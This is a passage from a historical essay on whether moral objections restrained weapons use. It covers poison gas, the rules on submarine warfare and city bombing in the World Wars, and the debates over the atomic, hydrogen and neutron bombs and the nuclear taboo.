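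But the value of gas varied with the target. Gas could sicken or kill a factory's workers but could not wreck the factory, as explosives could. It could be devastating against men packed onto a beach or sheltering in a cave. One British planner later recalled that he and his colleagues had concluded in 1943 that German gas on the Normandy beaches would be decisive, and an American expert calculated after the war that it could have delayed the invasion by six months. Low military value therefore helps to explain why Churchill did not get the gas raids he wanted on German cities, but not why Germany didn't use gas on the beaches or why the Americans didn't use it on the caves.

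Armies were also unready for gas, especially in 1939, when no major power had enough to start a gas war deliberately. Until the mid-1930s, the US Chemical Warfare Service had only about $1.5 million a year and some 500 soldiers. This was partly because of the Depression, but also because voters disliked gas and many officers found it dishonourable and took no interest in it. Frederic Brown, a historian of American gas policy whom SIPRI cites, thought this failure to absorb gas into ordinary military practice restrained its use more than the fear of retaliation did. Jeffrey Legro also examined military organisations when he compared gas with submarines and city bombing.

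The ethical objection to gas had most of its effect before the war. SIPRI judges that the law was virtually irrelevant when leaders decided whether to use gas, but that it had helped to keep gas from becoming a standard weapon, which left armies short of stocks and leaders reluctant to authorise its use. Price and Tannenwald go further and argue that, without the stigma, gas would possibly or even probably have become as routine as artillery. That may overstate the stigma's effect, since wind and supply problems also made gas hard to use, but armies have adopted other weapons that were hard to use.

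Stigma does not fully explain the restraint either. It did not restrain Churchill or Marshall, who wanted to use gas and gave way for other reasons. It was also weakening by the end of the war. In a poll of September 1944, 23 per cent of Americans favoured gassing Japanese cities, and by June 1945 40 per cent favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties. Price and Tannenwald explain the Italian gas attacks on Ethiopia by arguing that the taboo applied mainly to wars between "civilized" states. But Ethiopia had no gas, so it is unclear from this case whether Italy felt able to use it because it held Ethiopians in contempt or because it did not fear retaliation in kind.

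In the Second World War, states built enormous quantities of gas but reserved it for retaliation. In Europe, fear of retaliation and doubts about its military value would probably have kept it in storage even without moral objections. Those objections made more difference in the Pacific, where the military case for gas was stronger and Japan could do little to respond in kind.

### From Vietnam to Ukraine

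Gas remained rare after 1945, even in wars where the other side could not have retaliated with it. Price and Tannenwald list Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and Vietnam. These wars are better evidence for the stigma than anything in the European record, although in Vietnam the restraint covered only lethal gas. American forces there used large amounts of tear gas, along with chemicals that stripped leaves and destroyed crops.

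Egypt used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it on a far larger scale in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Germany had openly defended gas in 1915, arguing that it was no crueller than blowing men to pieces. Iraq did not admit using it until the last year of the war, and even then said that it supported the general prohibition and was only defending its territory. This change suggests that the stigma had grown stronger since 1915, though not strong enough to protect Iranian soldiers.

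The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further than the Geneva Protocol. It forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and requires them to destroy their stocks under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Several Arab governments objected that they were being asked to give up their deterrent while Israel kept its nuclear weapons, and Egypt has never joined. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared stock held by any member in July 2023.

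For a century, countries usually obeyed the ban on poison gas because the enemy might retaliate with gas. The major powers have now destroyed their declared chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so fear of chemical retaliation explains much less of their restraint than it did in 1944. Low military value may explain a good deal of it, because rich armies with precise missiles, and in some cases nuclear weapons, gave up little when they destroyed these weapons.

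Gas was still useful to the Syrian government, whose targets included civilians without masks. Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that a gas attack near Damascus in August 2013 provoked an international crisis, although a war that had already caused more than 100,000 casualties had not. Syria joined the convention under threat of American air strikes. In *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), Price argued that the episode had strengthened the norm, because both sides in Syria denied using gas and governments widely condemned it. But Scharre and Lamberth record that Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined, which undercuts part of his argument. The stigma helped bring Syria into the convention and remove the stocks it declared, but it did not stop the attacks.

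Chemicals have returned to the trenches in Russia's war in Ukraine. In May 2024 the US State Department concluded that Russia had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In reports published in November 2024 and in February and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front line contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not assign blame. Police may use CS on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of chemicals, including chloropicrin, had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations.

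The purpose appears to be the same one that interested officers in 1914, to drive men out of cover so that ordinary weapons can kill them. Ukraine has no chemical arsenal, so fear of retaliation in kind cannot explain why the findings of 2024 and 2025 concern irritants and chloropicrin rather than nerve gas. Stigma may be the reason, but Russia also has to consider how Ukraine's allies would respond to nerve gas, and tear gas dropped from a drone is enough to empty a trench.

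## Why did the limits on submarines and city bombing fail?

During the Second World War, the governments that had poison gas but did not use it sank merchant ships without warning and burned cities, although most of them had condemned both practices beforehand.

### A rule written for cruisers

Prize law, the customary law on capturing ships at sea, was older than the submarine. It allowed a warship to fire on an enemy warship without warning, but a merchant ship had to be stopped and searched. If the captain found contraband (goods useful to the enemy's war effort), he could seize the ship or, in some circumstances, sink it after making the crew safe. The rule applied the principle of distinction, because merchant sailors counted as civilians.

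A submarine had to surface to do any of this, and so lost the advantage of stealth. It had no room for another ship's crew and could seldom spare men to sail a captured ship into port, according to 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016). It was also fragile. Britain put deck guns on merchant ships, and early German submarines were so lightly armed that even these ships could outgun them, according to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*. Some British merchant ships flew neutral flags, and others, called Q-ships, hid their guns until a submarine came close. The British government said publicly that it had armed its merchant ships only for defence, but Scharre and Lamberth quote its instructions allowing captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile.

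Germany mostly obeyed prize law for the first six months of the First World War. On 4 February 1915 it declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone in which it would sink enemy merchant ships without warning, and called this a response to the British blockade. On 7 May a U-boat sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, including 128 Americans. Germany gave way only in August, after three more Americans died on the *Arabic* and the United States threatened to break off relations. It then forbade attacks on liners and moved its campaign to the Mediterranean, where few Americans sailed.

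A second submarine campaign around Britain began on 1 March 1916 and lasted less than eight weeks. It ended after a torpedo injured Americans aboard the *Sussex* and the United States again threatened to break off relations. On 4 May, Germany promised to follow prize law, but warned that neutrals could not expect it to restrict "an effective weapon" while Britain kept breaking the law. *The Secretary of State to the German Ambassador (Bernstorff)*, the U.S. State Department's reply to Germany's next change of policy, quotes both the threat and the promise.

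Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February 1917, after about nine months of restraint. It now had more than 100 submarines, compared with about thirty in early 1915, and its people were going hungry. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month for six months would force Britain to surrender, and the naval staff expected this to happen before American troops could affect the war. U-boats sank 860,000 tons in April, the month in which the United States declared war. But Britain then organised its merchant ships into escorted convoys, and losses fell.

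Germany had restricted its submarine attacks around Britain for more than half of the two years before February 1917. The objection to sinking ships without warning therefore delayed the full campaign, but mainly because Americans shared it and their government was strong enough to threaten Germany. German leaders accepted the risk of war with the United States once they thought they could win before American entry made a difference. The delay had also done them less harm in 1915, when they had too few submarines to starve Britain anyway.

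### Abolition and the London rules

Britain had come close to economic collapse in 1917, and at the Washington naval conference in December 1921 it proposed abolishing submarines. Its spokesman, Lord Lee, said submarines were more objectionable than battleships, according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. He also complained that countries with large merchant fleets would have to pay for more anti-submarine craft. Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet, so abolition would have suited its interests as well as its principles. France blocked the proposal, saying it needed submarines to defend its coasts and colonies. The United States did not support abolition either, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*.

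Britain got a stricter rule instead. The unratified Washington treaty of 1922 said that a submarine that could not obey prize law had to leave the merchant ship alone. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 restated the substance of prize law, and the London Protocol of 6 November 1936 copied the treaty's wording so that other countries could join. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in "a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was suitable and land or another ship was near. *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (lagen.nu, 1936) lists 53 parties, including Germany.

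On 3 September 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow these rules. Within a day a U-boat sank the liner *Athenia*, against orders, and the Germans altered the boat's log to hide it. British merchant ships had instructions to report any submarine by radio, and Britain soon began arming them and told them to ram U-boats. On 24 September Germany permitted immediate attacks on ships that used their radios when ordered to stop. On 17 October it permitted attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships except passenger liners, so the central rule had lasted about six weeks.

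Neutral ships lost their protection in stages. In January 1940 Germany authorised U-boats to sink ships without warning in parts of the sea near Britain, but told them to spare American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet vessels. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, written by three American naval officers who attended the later trial of U-boat commander Admiral Karl Dönitz, describes these orders. In shallow waters, captains had to hide their torpedo tracks and falsify their logs so that Germany could blame mines. The secrecy suggests that Germany still expected consequences for breaking the rule openly, and the exceptions show which countries it was afraid to anger.

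The United States abandoned the rule within hours of entering the war. At 5:52 p.m. in Washington on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, Admiral Harold Stark ordered the navy to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the American submarine officer Joel Holwitt, gives the time of the order. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Holwitt argues that Pearl Harbor was not the only reason for the decision. He also found that naval officers deliberately kept the matter from civilian policy makers (Navy Reads, 2016). If he is right, the people most likely to raise a moral or diplomatic objection had little chance to do so.

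In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal had to decide whether the rule still had any force. It declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships, according to the judgment reproduced by TracesOfWar. But it found that he had violated the Protocol by ordering U-boats to sink neutral ships in the declared zones and by forbidding them to rescue survivors. His lawyers argued that rescue would have endangered the submarine, but the judges answered that a captain who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship pass.

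The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules on submarine warfare, but they did not count these violations when they set his sentence. One reason was a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Another was Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison for his other crimes. The submarine rules remained law, even though the tribunal would not punish a German for breaking them when the victors had done the same.

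### From Warsaw to Tokyo

The written rules on bombing were weaker than those on submarines. The Hague conference of 1907 had forbidden attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means". In 1923 several governments negotiated the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, but no government ratified them. They would have banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians and required bombers to leave a military target alone if they could not attack it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front line, however, bombers could still have attacked a town if the troops there seemed important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

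City bombing also had moral defenders. Between the wars, some airmen argued that fear of ruined cities would deter governments from fighting or make them surrender quickly. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet expected bombed populations to rise up and demand peace. Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), claimed that bombing had twenty times as much effect on morale as on material, apparently without evidence.

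On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the European governments to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their enemies did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway and argued that the attack was lawful because the city was defended. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that Poland's inability to retaliate mattered more. Polish aircraft made only one raid on Germany.

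Germany was more careful with Britain, which had a bomber force. Hitler ordered his commanders "not to provoke the initiation of aerial warfare", and for eight months the British attacked German ships but not targets on German soil. On 14 May 1940 German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,000 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. The next night Britain began bombing oil and railway targets in the Ruhr. Its crews were so inaccurate that in practice they bombed the surrounding towns.

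German orders that summer still confined attacks on Britain to military and industrial targets, and Hitler reserved for himself any decision on "terror attacks". On the night of 24 August, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and on 7 September Germany began the Blitz, a bombing campaign that killed more than 40,000 British civilians by the following May. The restraint had lasted eight months if it ended with the bombing of the Ruhr, or almost exactly a year if it ended with the Blitz.

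Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse to accident, miscalculation and emotion, because neither government had decided it would gain from bombing cities. That explains August 1940 reasonably well, but not what followed. In 1941 a British study of bombing photographs found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had hit their targets had come within five miles of them. The RAF could have stopped bombing at night or chosen a target it could hit. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry told it to focus on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, which meant bombing whole districts. Raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed nearly 40,000 people, and the raids on Dresden in February 1945 killed about 25,000.

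The Americans took longer to adopt this policy. Their air force had planned for daylight attacks on particular factories, mainly because its officers thought that would win a war fastest. Cloud over Germany often forced them to bomb by radar, with results much like those of the British. In November 1944 they began regular raids on Tokyo from new bases in the Mariana Islands, and high winds and cloud spoiled their aim there too. General Curtis LeMay, who took command in January, switched to low-level night attacks with incendiaries. On the night of 9–10 March 1945 his bombers burned about sixteen square miles of Tokyo and killed an estimated 80,000 to 100,000 people.

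The firebombing of Tokyo came more than three years after Pearl Harbor, but for most of that time the United States had no means of bombing Japan on this scale. The attempt to hit only particular targets in Tokyo lasted less than four months from the first raids out of the Marianas. Japan could not bomb American cities in return, and LeMay went on to burn dozens of other Japanese cities before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

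### What each military had prepared to do

Jeffrey Legro, an American political scientist, compared submarines, bombing and gas in the Second World War to find out why only the restraint on gas survived. The strength of each rule, meaning how precise, long-standing and widely accepted it was, predicts the outcomes poorly. The submarine rule was at least as precise as the ban on gas, and governments had reaffirmed it only three years before the war, yet it was the first to collapse.

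Legro found that organisational culture was a better predictor. By this he meant the way of fighting that each service believed in and had trained for. The German navy had prepared its U-boats to attack trade, and it pressed for permission to do so freely. Britain's navy saw submarines as support for its battle fleet and was slower to turn them on merchant ships. The RAF had organised itself around long-range bombing, while the German air force had trained mainly to support the army. No major army had built its plans around gas.

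Legro's theory also helps explain why some incidents led to escalation and others did not. Stray bombs on London led to wider bombing of cities, but a few incidents with gas in Poland in 1939, possibly accidental or unauthorised, did not lead to wider use of gas. Legro argued that military organisations tend to treat an accident as a reason to escalate when they already want to use the weapon.

The main objection to Legro's argument is that organisational culture may not be an independent cause. Armies neglected gas partly because the public and many officers found it disgraceful, so the moral rule may have worked through the culture. Culture can also follow from strategic need. Germany's surface fleet was too weak to challenge Britain's, so almost any German admiral would have wanted submarines, and after the fall of France bombers were one of the few ways Britain could attack Germany. The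 American navy fits Legro's argument poorly. It had trained its submarines mainly to attack warships, but it sent them against merchant ships on the first day of the war because Japan depended on imports by sea. Legro's comparison is good evidence that a strong rule is not enough, but weaker evidence that habit matters more than military value.

### Partial rules and total bans

Scharre and Lamberth instead argue that "no gas" survived because it was simple, whereas the rules for submarines and bombers allowed the weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others. They borrow the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that enemies who cannot negotiate need a line that both will recognise. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Leaders could also keep gas locked away, but bombers were already in use, and tired crews flying at night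 decided where to drop the bombs.

The argument fits the bombing of 1940 well. Both governments wanted to spare their own cities, and neither could tell a navigator's mistake from a change of policy. It fits submarines less well, because everyone understood the London Protocol and a clearer rule would not have helped. Germany broke it knowingly, and the American naval officers at Nuremberg concluded that submarines could not have attacked trade effectively while obeying it.

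Total bans also look stronger than they are because governments tend to accept them only for weapons they can do without. France would not give up the submarine in 1921, so only a partial rule was possible. Even the ban on gas was partial in a sense, since many governments had reserved the right to use it in retaliation.

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 banned Germany from building or buying any submarines, a rule as simple as "no gas". It kept U-boats out of the German fleet for sixteen years, although German engineers continued to design submarines abroad. In 1935 Hitler's government repudiated the treaty's military limits, and Britain, which had called for a worldwide ban on submarines in 1921, signed an agreement that let Germany have them again.

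## Did moral objections restrain nuclear weapons?

The atomic bombs of August 1945 killed more than a hundred thousand people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no country has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since. But governments kept building them, and by 1953 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. Moral objections could have affected whether states built nuclear weapons, whether they used them, or which types they adopted, and the evidence differs for each.

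### The petitions of 1945

Almost no scientists challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, as Galison and Bernstein found in *In Any Light* (1989). Many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the bomb, because they feared that Germany would get one first. The bomb was almost finished when Germany surrendered in May 1945, so scientists who now had doubts could only hope to influence its use.

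In June 1945 a group in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb before dropping it on Japan. Much of their case was strategic. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes their argument that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start to lengthen its lead. Four senior physicists advising the government replied, in the Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. One of them, Arthur Compton, also made a moral case for using the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote that Franck's group had overlooked the lives the bomb would probably save, and that unless someone used it in this war, the world would have no adequate warning about the next war.

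The physicist Leo Szilard had helped start the project and now tried to reach President Truman directly. On 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test, he and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). An early draft had opposed any use of the bomb. In the milder final version, they asked Truman not to use it unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first.

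Truman never saw Szilard's petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it up to General Leslie Groves, who headed the project. Groves held it until August, and an assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb, talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures there.

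The petition did not delay the bombing of Hiroshima, and it might not have changed much even if it had reached Truman. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan rejected them. Szilard could have objected that the terms lacked detail, since they left out the fate of the emperor, but Truman could have answered that he had met the petition's main condition.

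### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists at first called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to start the fusion of deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is what a ship or aircraft can carry.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, proposed an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. On 30 October the committee reported that all eight members present opposed an all-out effort, although they gave it a better than even chance of producing a weapon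 within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They wrote that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also thought the United States did not need it, because it could retaliate against a Soviet attack just as effectively with atomic bombs. The Nobel laureates Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to renounce it only if the Soviet Union would too.

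The advisers did not object to nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they urged the commission to study ways of producing more fissionable material and to work harder on battlefield atomic weapons.

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the Super, or hydrogen bomb. In the commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), its chairman, David Lilienthal, warned that much of the world would conclude that America was resigned to war. Gordon Dean feared that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a monopoly. But even Dean and Lewis Strauss, who were in the minority, suggested approaching Moscow secretly about international control before going ahead.

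The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) addressed moral objections in one sentence of their memorandum of 23 November, saying that military considerations "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological and moral objections. They wrote that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States to lack it. They later made a moral argument of their own, saying that they did not intend to kill a city's inhabitants, even if they could foresee it, and that the blame for a nuclear war would fall on whoever started it. The physicist Hans Bethe replied that the main moral difference between America and its enemy lay in the means each would use, and that America would lose that difference by destroying cities.

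Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, thought the advisers had contradicted themselves. In a letter to Truman that the State Department later published, he asked why they singled out the Super if atomic bombs could do the same job. If it was a new order of weapon, he argued, it must be militarily decisive. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. The advisers had a reasonable answer, which was that hardly any military target was big enough to need such an explosion. Most of the extra power would kill civilians, so the Super could be much worse than an atomic bomb without being much more useful. McMahon also asked why it mattered whether people died from many bombs or one, since American bombers had already burned whole cities, and this was harder for the advisers to answer.

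On 31 January 1950 three senior advisers, including Lilienthal, brought Truman a recommendation to proceed with the hydrogen bomb. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they all nodded, and he said there was then no choice. That day he wrote to Lilienthal ordering work on the bomb's technical feasibility (Truman, 1950). Truman publicly said only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

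Less than four months had passed since Strauss's proposal, and the government would have spent some of that time on consultation even if nobody had objected. The delay may not have postponed the bomb, because nobody yet had a workable design. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised one in 1951, and the United States tested the first full-scale device on 1 November 1952.

Moral objections may have delayed the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, more before 1949. Several leading physicists turned against it after Hiroshima, and until early 1947 hardly anyone but Teller pressed for it. But Los Alamos had already made it a low priority during the war, partly because it seemed to need tritium, a form of hydrogen that was extremely hard to produce. The objections therefore caused a short delay at most.

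### Why the builders had so little influence

The advisers who opposed the Super, or hydrogen bomb, in 1949 were among the leading experts on nuclear weapons, and several had helped build the first ones. They failed partly because they followed the secrecy rules and kept the argument from the public. McGeorge Bundy pointed out in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman decided before any public debate could begin. Meanwhile, Strauss, Teller and McMahon lobbied the Pentagon and the White House in favor of the bomb. Rabi, one of the advisers, later regretted leaving the lobbying to the other side.

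The objectors could also be replaced. Some physicists refused to work on the bomb. This was an early case of supplier refusal, in which engineers or companies withhold their technology from a military purpose, as some AI engineers have done since. But Teller and others were eager to do the work, so a refusal could slow the project only if nobody else had the objector's skills.

Galison and Bernstein show that most of the leading scientists changed sides on the Super at least once. Fermi recommended work on it in 1944, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again in 1947 and called it evil in 1949. After the breakthrough of 1951, he, Rabi and Bethe all worked on it, at least part time. Bethe had always been open to helping if the Soviet Union seemed likely to get the bomb, and he now believed America was in a race it had to win. The scientists' moral views depended on what they expected the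 enemy to do, much as Truman's decision did.

An American promise not to develop the hydrogen bomb could not reassure Truman about the Russians. Fermi and Rabi's proposal might have reassured him, because they expected other countries to be able to detect a test. Bundy argued that their proposal amounted to a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. No one developed the idea or put it to Truman. The physicist Herbert York later calculated that the United States could safely have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen test before starting work. Bundy found this technically convincing, but thought that a president who held back alone would have suffered severe political damage once the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead.

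Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union asked the other to forgo the hydrogen bomb, so the dispute of 1949 is weak evidence that they could never have agreed to do so. The chance of agreement was probably small. Bundy found no sign that the Soviet government hesitated over its own bomb, and he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a test ban.

### The argument for a nuclear taboo

Objections to using nuclear weapons have had more effect. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) argues that a taboo developed after 1945 and made their use seem illegitimate as well as dangerous. She calls the usual explanation for their non-use, deterrence through fear of retaliation by an enemy or its allies, wrong or incomplete. The United States also held back against countries that had no nuclear weapons, even when the fighting was going badly. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, she traces the taboo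 to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons, Cold War power politics, and efforts by countries without the bomb to discredit it.

Tannenwald's book on the nuclear taboo compares the atomic bombing of Japan with the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars, when American leaders considered using nuclear weapons but did not.

During the Korean War, US officials worried that other countries would judge the use of atomic weapons immoral. On 4 November 1950 Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, advised that an atomic bomb used only on military targets might work and kill few civilians. But he opposed using it because it could leave the United States in a "disadvantageous moral position", according to *Containing the Atom*. His colleague John Emmerson warned that dropping another atomic bomb on Asians would cause revulsion across the continent, according to the History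 News Network. These arguments could persuade Truman even if he didn't consider the bomb immoral himself, as long as he believed that the countries whose support he needed would.

President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, had fewer scruples. He said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* describes how Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained in 1953 about the moral inhibitions on using the bomb. Dulles wanted to break down what he regarded as a false distinction between atomic and other weapons. His complaint is some of the best evidence that the inhibition was real, because he had no wish to exaggerate it.

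The generals also had practical doubts. According to a State Department record of a meeting with the Joint Chiefs, General Lawton Collins said that Chinese and North Korean troops were poor targets because they were well dug in along 150 miles of front, while the American supply ports at Pusan and Inchon were excellent ones. The Soviet Union had only a small arsenal, but one bomb on Pusan could have done serious damage. The military case against using the bomb in Korea was strong, though Eisenhower still considered it.

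The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. Four scientists who studied the question for the Pentagon in 1967 concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little against scattered troops in forests, and that American bases would be very exposed if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons. They made only military arguments, but one of them, Freeman Dyson, later said they had undertaken the study because a senior official's casual talk of using a nuclear weapon had alarmed them. Their arguments therefore do not prove that their motives were purely military, and the same is true of the British planners who advised Churchill on gas.

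Richard Nixon came closer to breaking the taboo, at least in conversation. On a White House tape from April 1972, he suggested using a nuclear bomb on North Vietnam, and Henry Kissinger replied that this would be too much. Nixon may have been venting, but he would not have raised the idea if he had found nuclear use strictly unthinkable.

By 1991 the United States had little reason to fear retaliation, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was not going to fight for it. President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones, although his officials publicly hinted otherwise. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops in the desert. The study found that it would take many small nuclear weapons to seriously damage one armoured division, which confirmed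 his belief that they were impractical. The United States could also win easily without them, so the Gulf War shows little about what its leaders would have done if they had needed nuclear weapons.

Some scholars speak instead of a tradition of non-use, which states keep up out of self-interest. On this view, American leaders feared setting a precedent because the United States was strong in conventional war and had much to lose if nuclear weapons became ordinary. Tannenwald acknowledges that such accounts can easily accommodate a taboo, since weapons this destructive give every state a reason to want a convention against using them.

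The two explanations are hard to separate because a precedent matters only if people already treat nuclear weapons as special. Nobody worried about the precedent a large conventional bomb would set. Moral revulsion after Hiroshima helped create that special status, and even leaders who did not share the revulsion then had reasons to respect the status. Ethical objections therefore probably limited the use of nuclear weapons. Their effect is clearest in the Korean War, when officials wrote about the moral drawbacks of using the weapons, though poor targets and vulnerable ports would have discouraged their use anyway.

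### What survey experiments have found

If a taboo made nuclear use unthinkable, ordinary people would reject it even when it offered a military advantage. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested this on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a Syrian laboratory, which the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear missiles. Either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the group.

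When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 45 per cent, about half did. The researchers concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness. But the first result does show some aversion, since people with no preference between the weapons would have split about evenly.

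In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test, modelled on the choice Truman faced in 1945. In their scenario Iran attacks an American warship, and the American invasion that follows stalls. The president can continue the ground war, in which about 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, and killing 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent of the Americans surveyed preferred the bomb, and 48 per cent still preferred it when the expected death toll rose to two million. Another group could choose a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000 people, and 67 per cent preferred it to the ground war. The 11-point gap between the two versions with 100,000 deaths is a rough measure of how much the use of a nuclear weapon in itself reduced support for the attack.

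Later experiments had mixed results. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) found that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also back nuclear strikes that had a clear military advantage. But Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated part of the Iranian experiment with different questions and found that prompting Americans to think about the laws of war reduced their support for bombing the city. People may hold moral objections that they don't apply until someone reminds them, as lawyers, allies and newspapers might in a real crisis.

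*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, makes the more basic criticism that sorting motives into rational calculation and moral norms, as survey researchers usually do, hides the different ways states come to use or not use nuclear weapons. Nitze's advice on Korea is hard to sort this way because it was a calculation of advantage that depended on other people's moral views.

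The surveys are good evidence that American voters might not punish a president for a nuclear strike that saved American soldiers. They are much weaker evidence about what a president would do, because respondents bear no responsibility for the dead and do not have to deal with allies afterward. Reid Pauly (2018) studied declassified Cold War exercises in which American officials and military officers simulated crises. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. They knew it was a game, but they had a better idea than most survey respondents of what would follow a nuclear strike.

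### The neutron bomb

In June 1977 the Washington Post revealed that the government was seeking money to produce a neutron warhead for the Lance, a short-range missile based in Europe. A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast and heat. NATO planners wanted it to kill Soviet tank crews in West Germany while destroying fewer of the surrounding towns.

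Supporters thought the neutron bomb more humane than the nuclear weapons already in Europe because it would do less damage. Opponents objected that this would tempt generals to use it, and so make nuclear war more likely. Many people were also disgusted by the idea of a weapon that killed people and spared property. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called it a perversion of human thinking. More than a million people in the Netherlands signed a petition against it, and the Dutch defence minister resigned in March 1978 because his government would not condemn it. The Soviet government ran a large propaganda campaign against the bomb, but the campaign did not create the disgust.

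President Jimmy Carter would not produce the warheads unless European governments agreed to accept them. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, would accept them only if another country on the continent did too. The allies had nearly settled on a compromise when Carter backed out, and on 7 April 1978 he announced that he would defer production. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recorded that Carter feared going down in history as the president who had introduced a bomb that killed people and left buildings standing. This is unusually direct evidence that stigma affected a decision about a weapon.

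The programme continued after the deferral. In October 1978 Carter ordered production of the special components, to be stored separately. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered the complete weapons, and American factories built several hundred warheads for Lance missiles and artillery. He kept them in the United States because European governments still did not want them. None had reached Europe by the time the United States retired its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons in the early 1990s.

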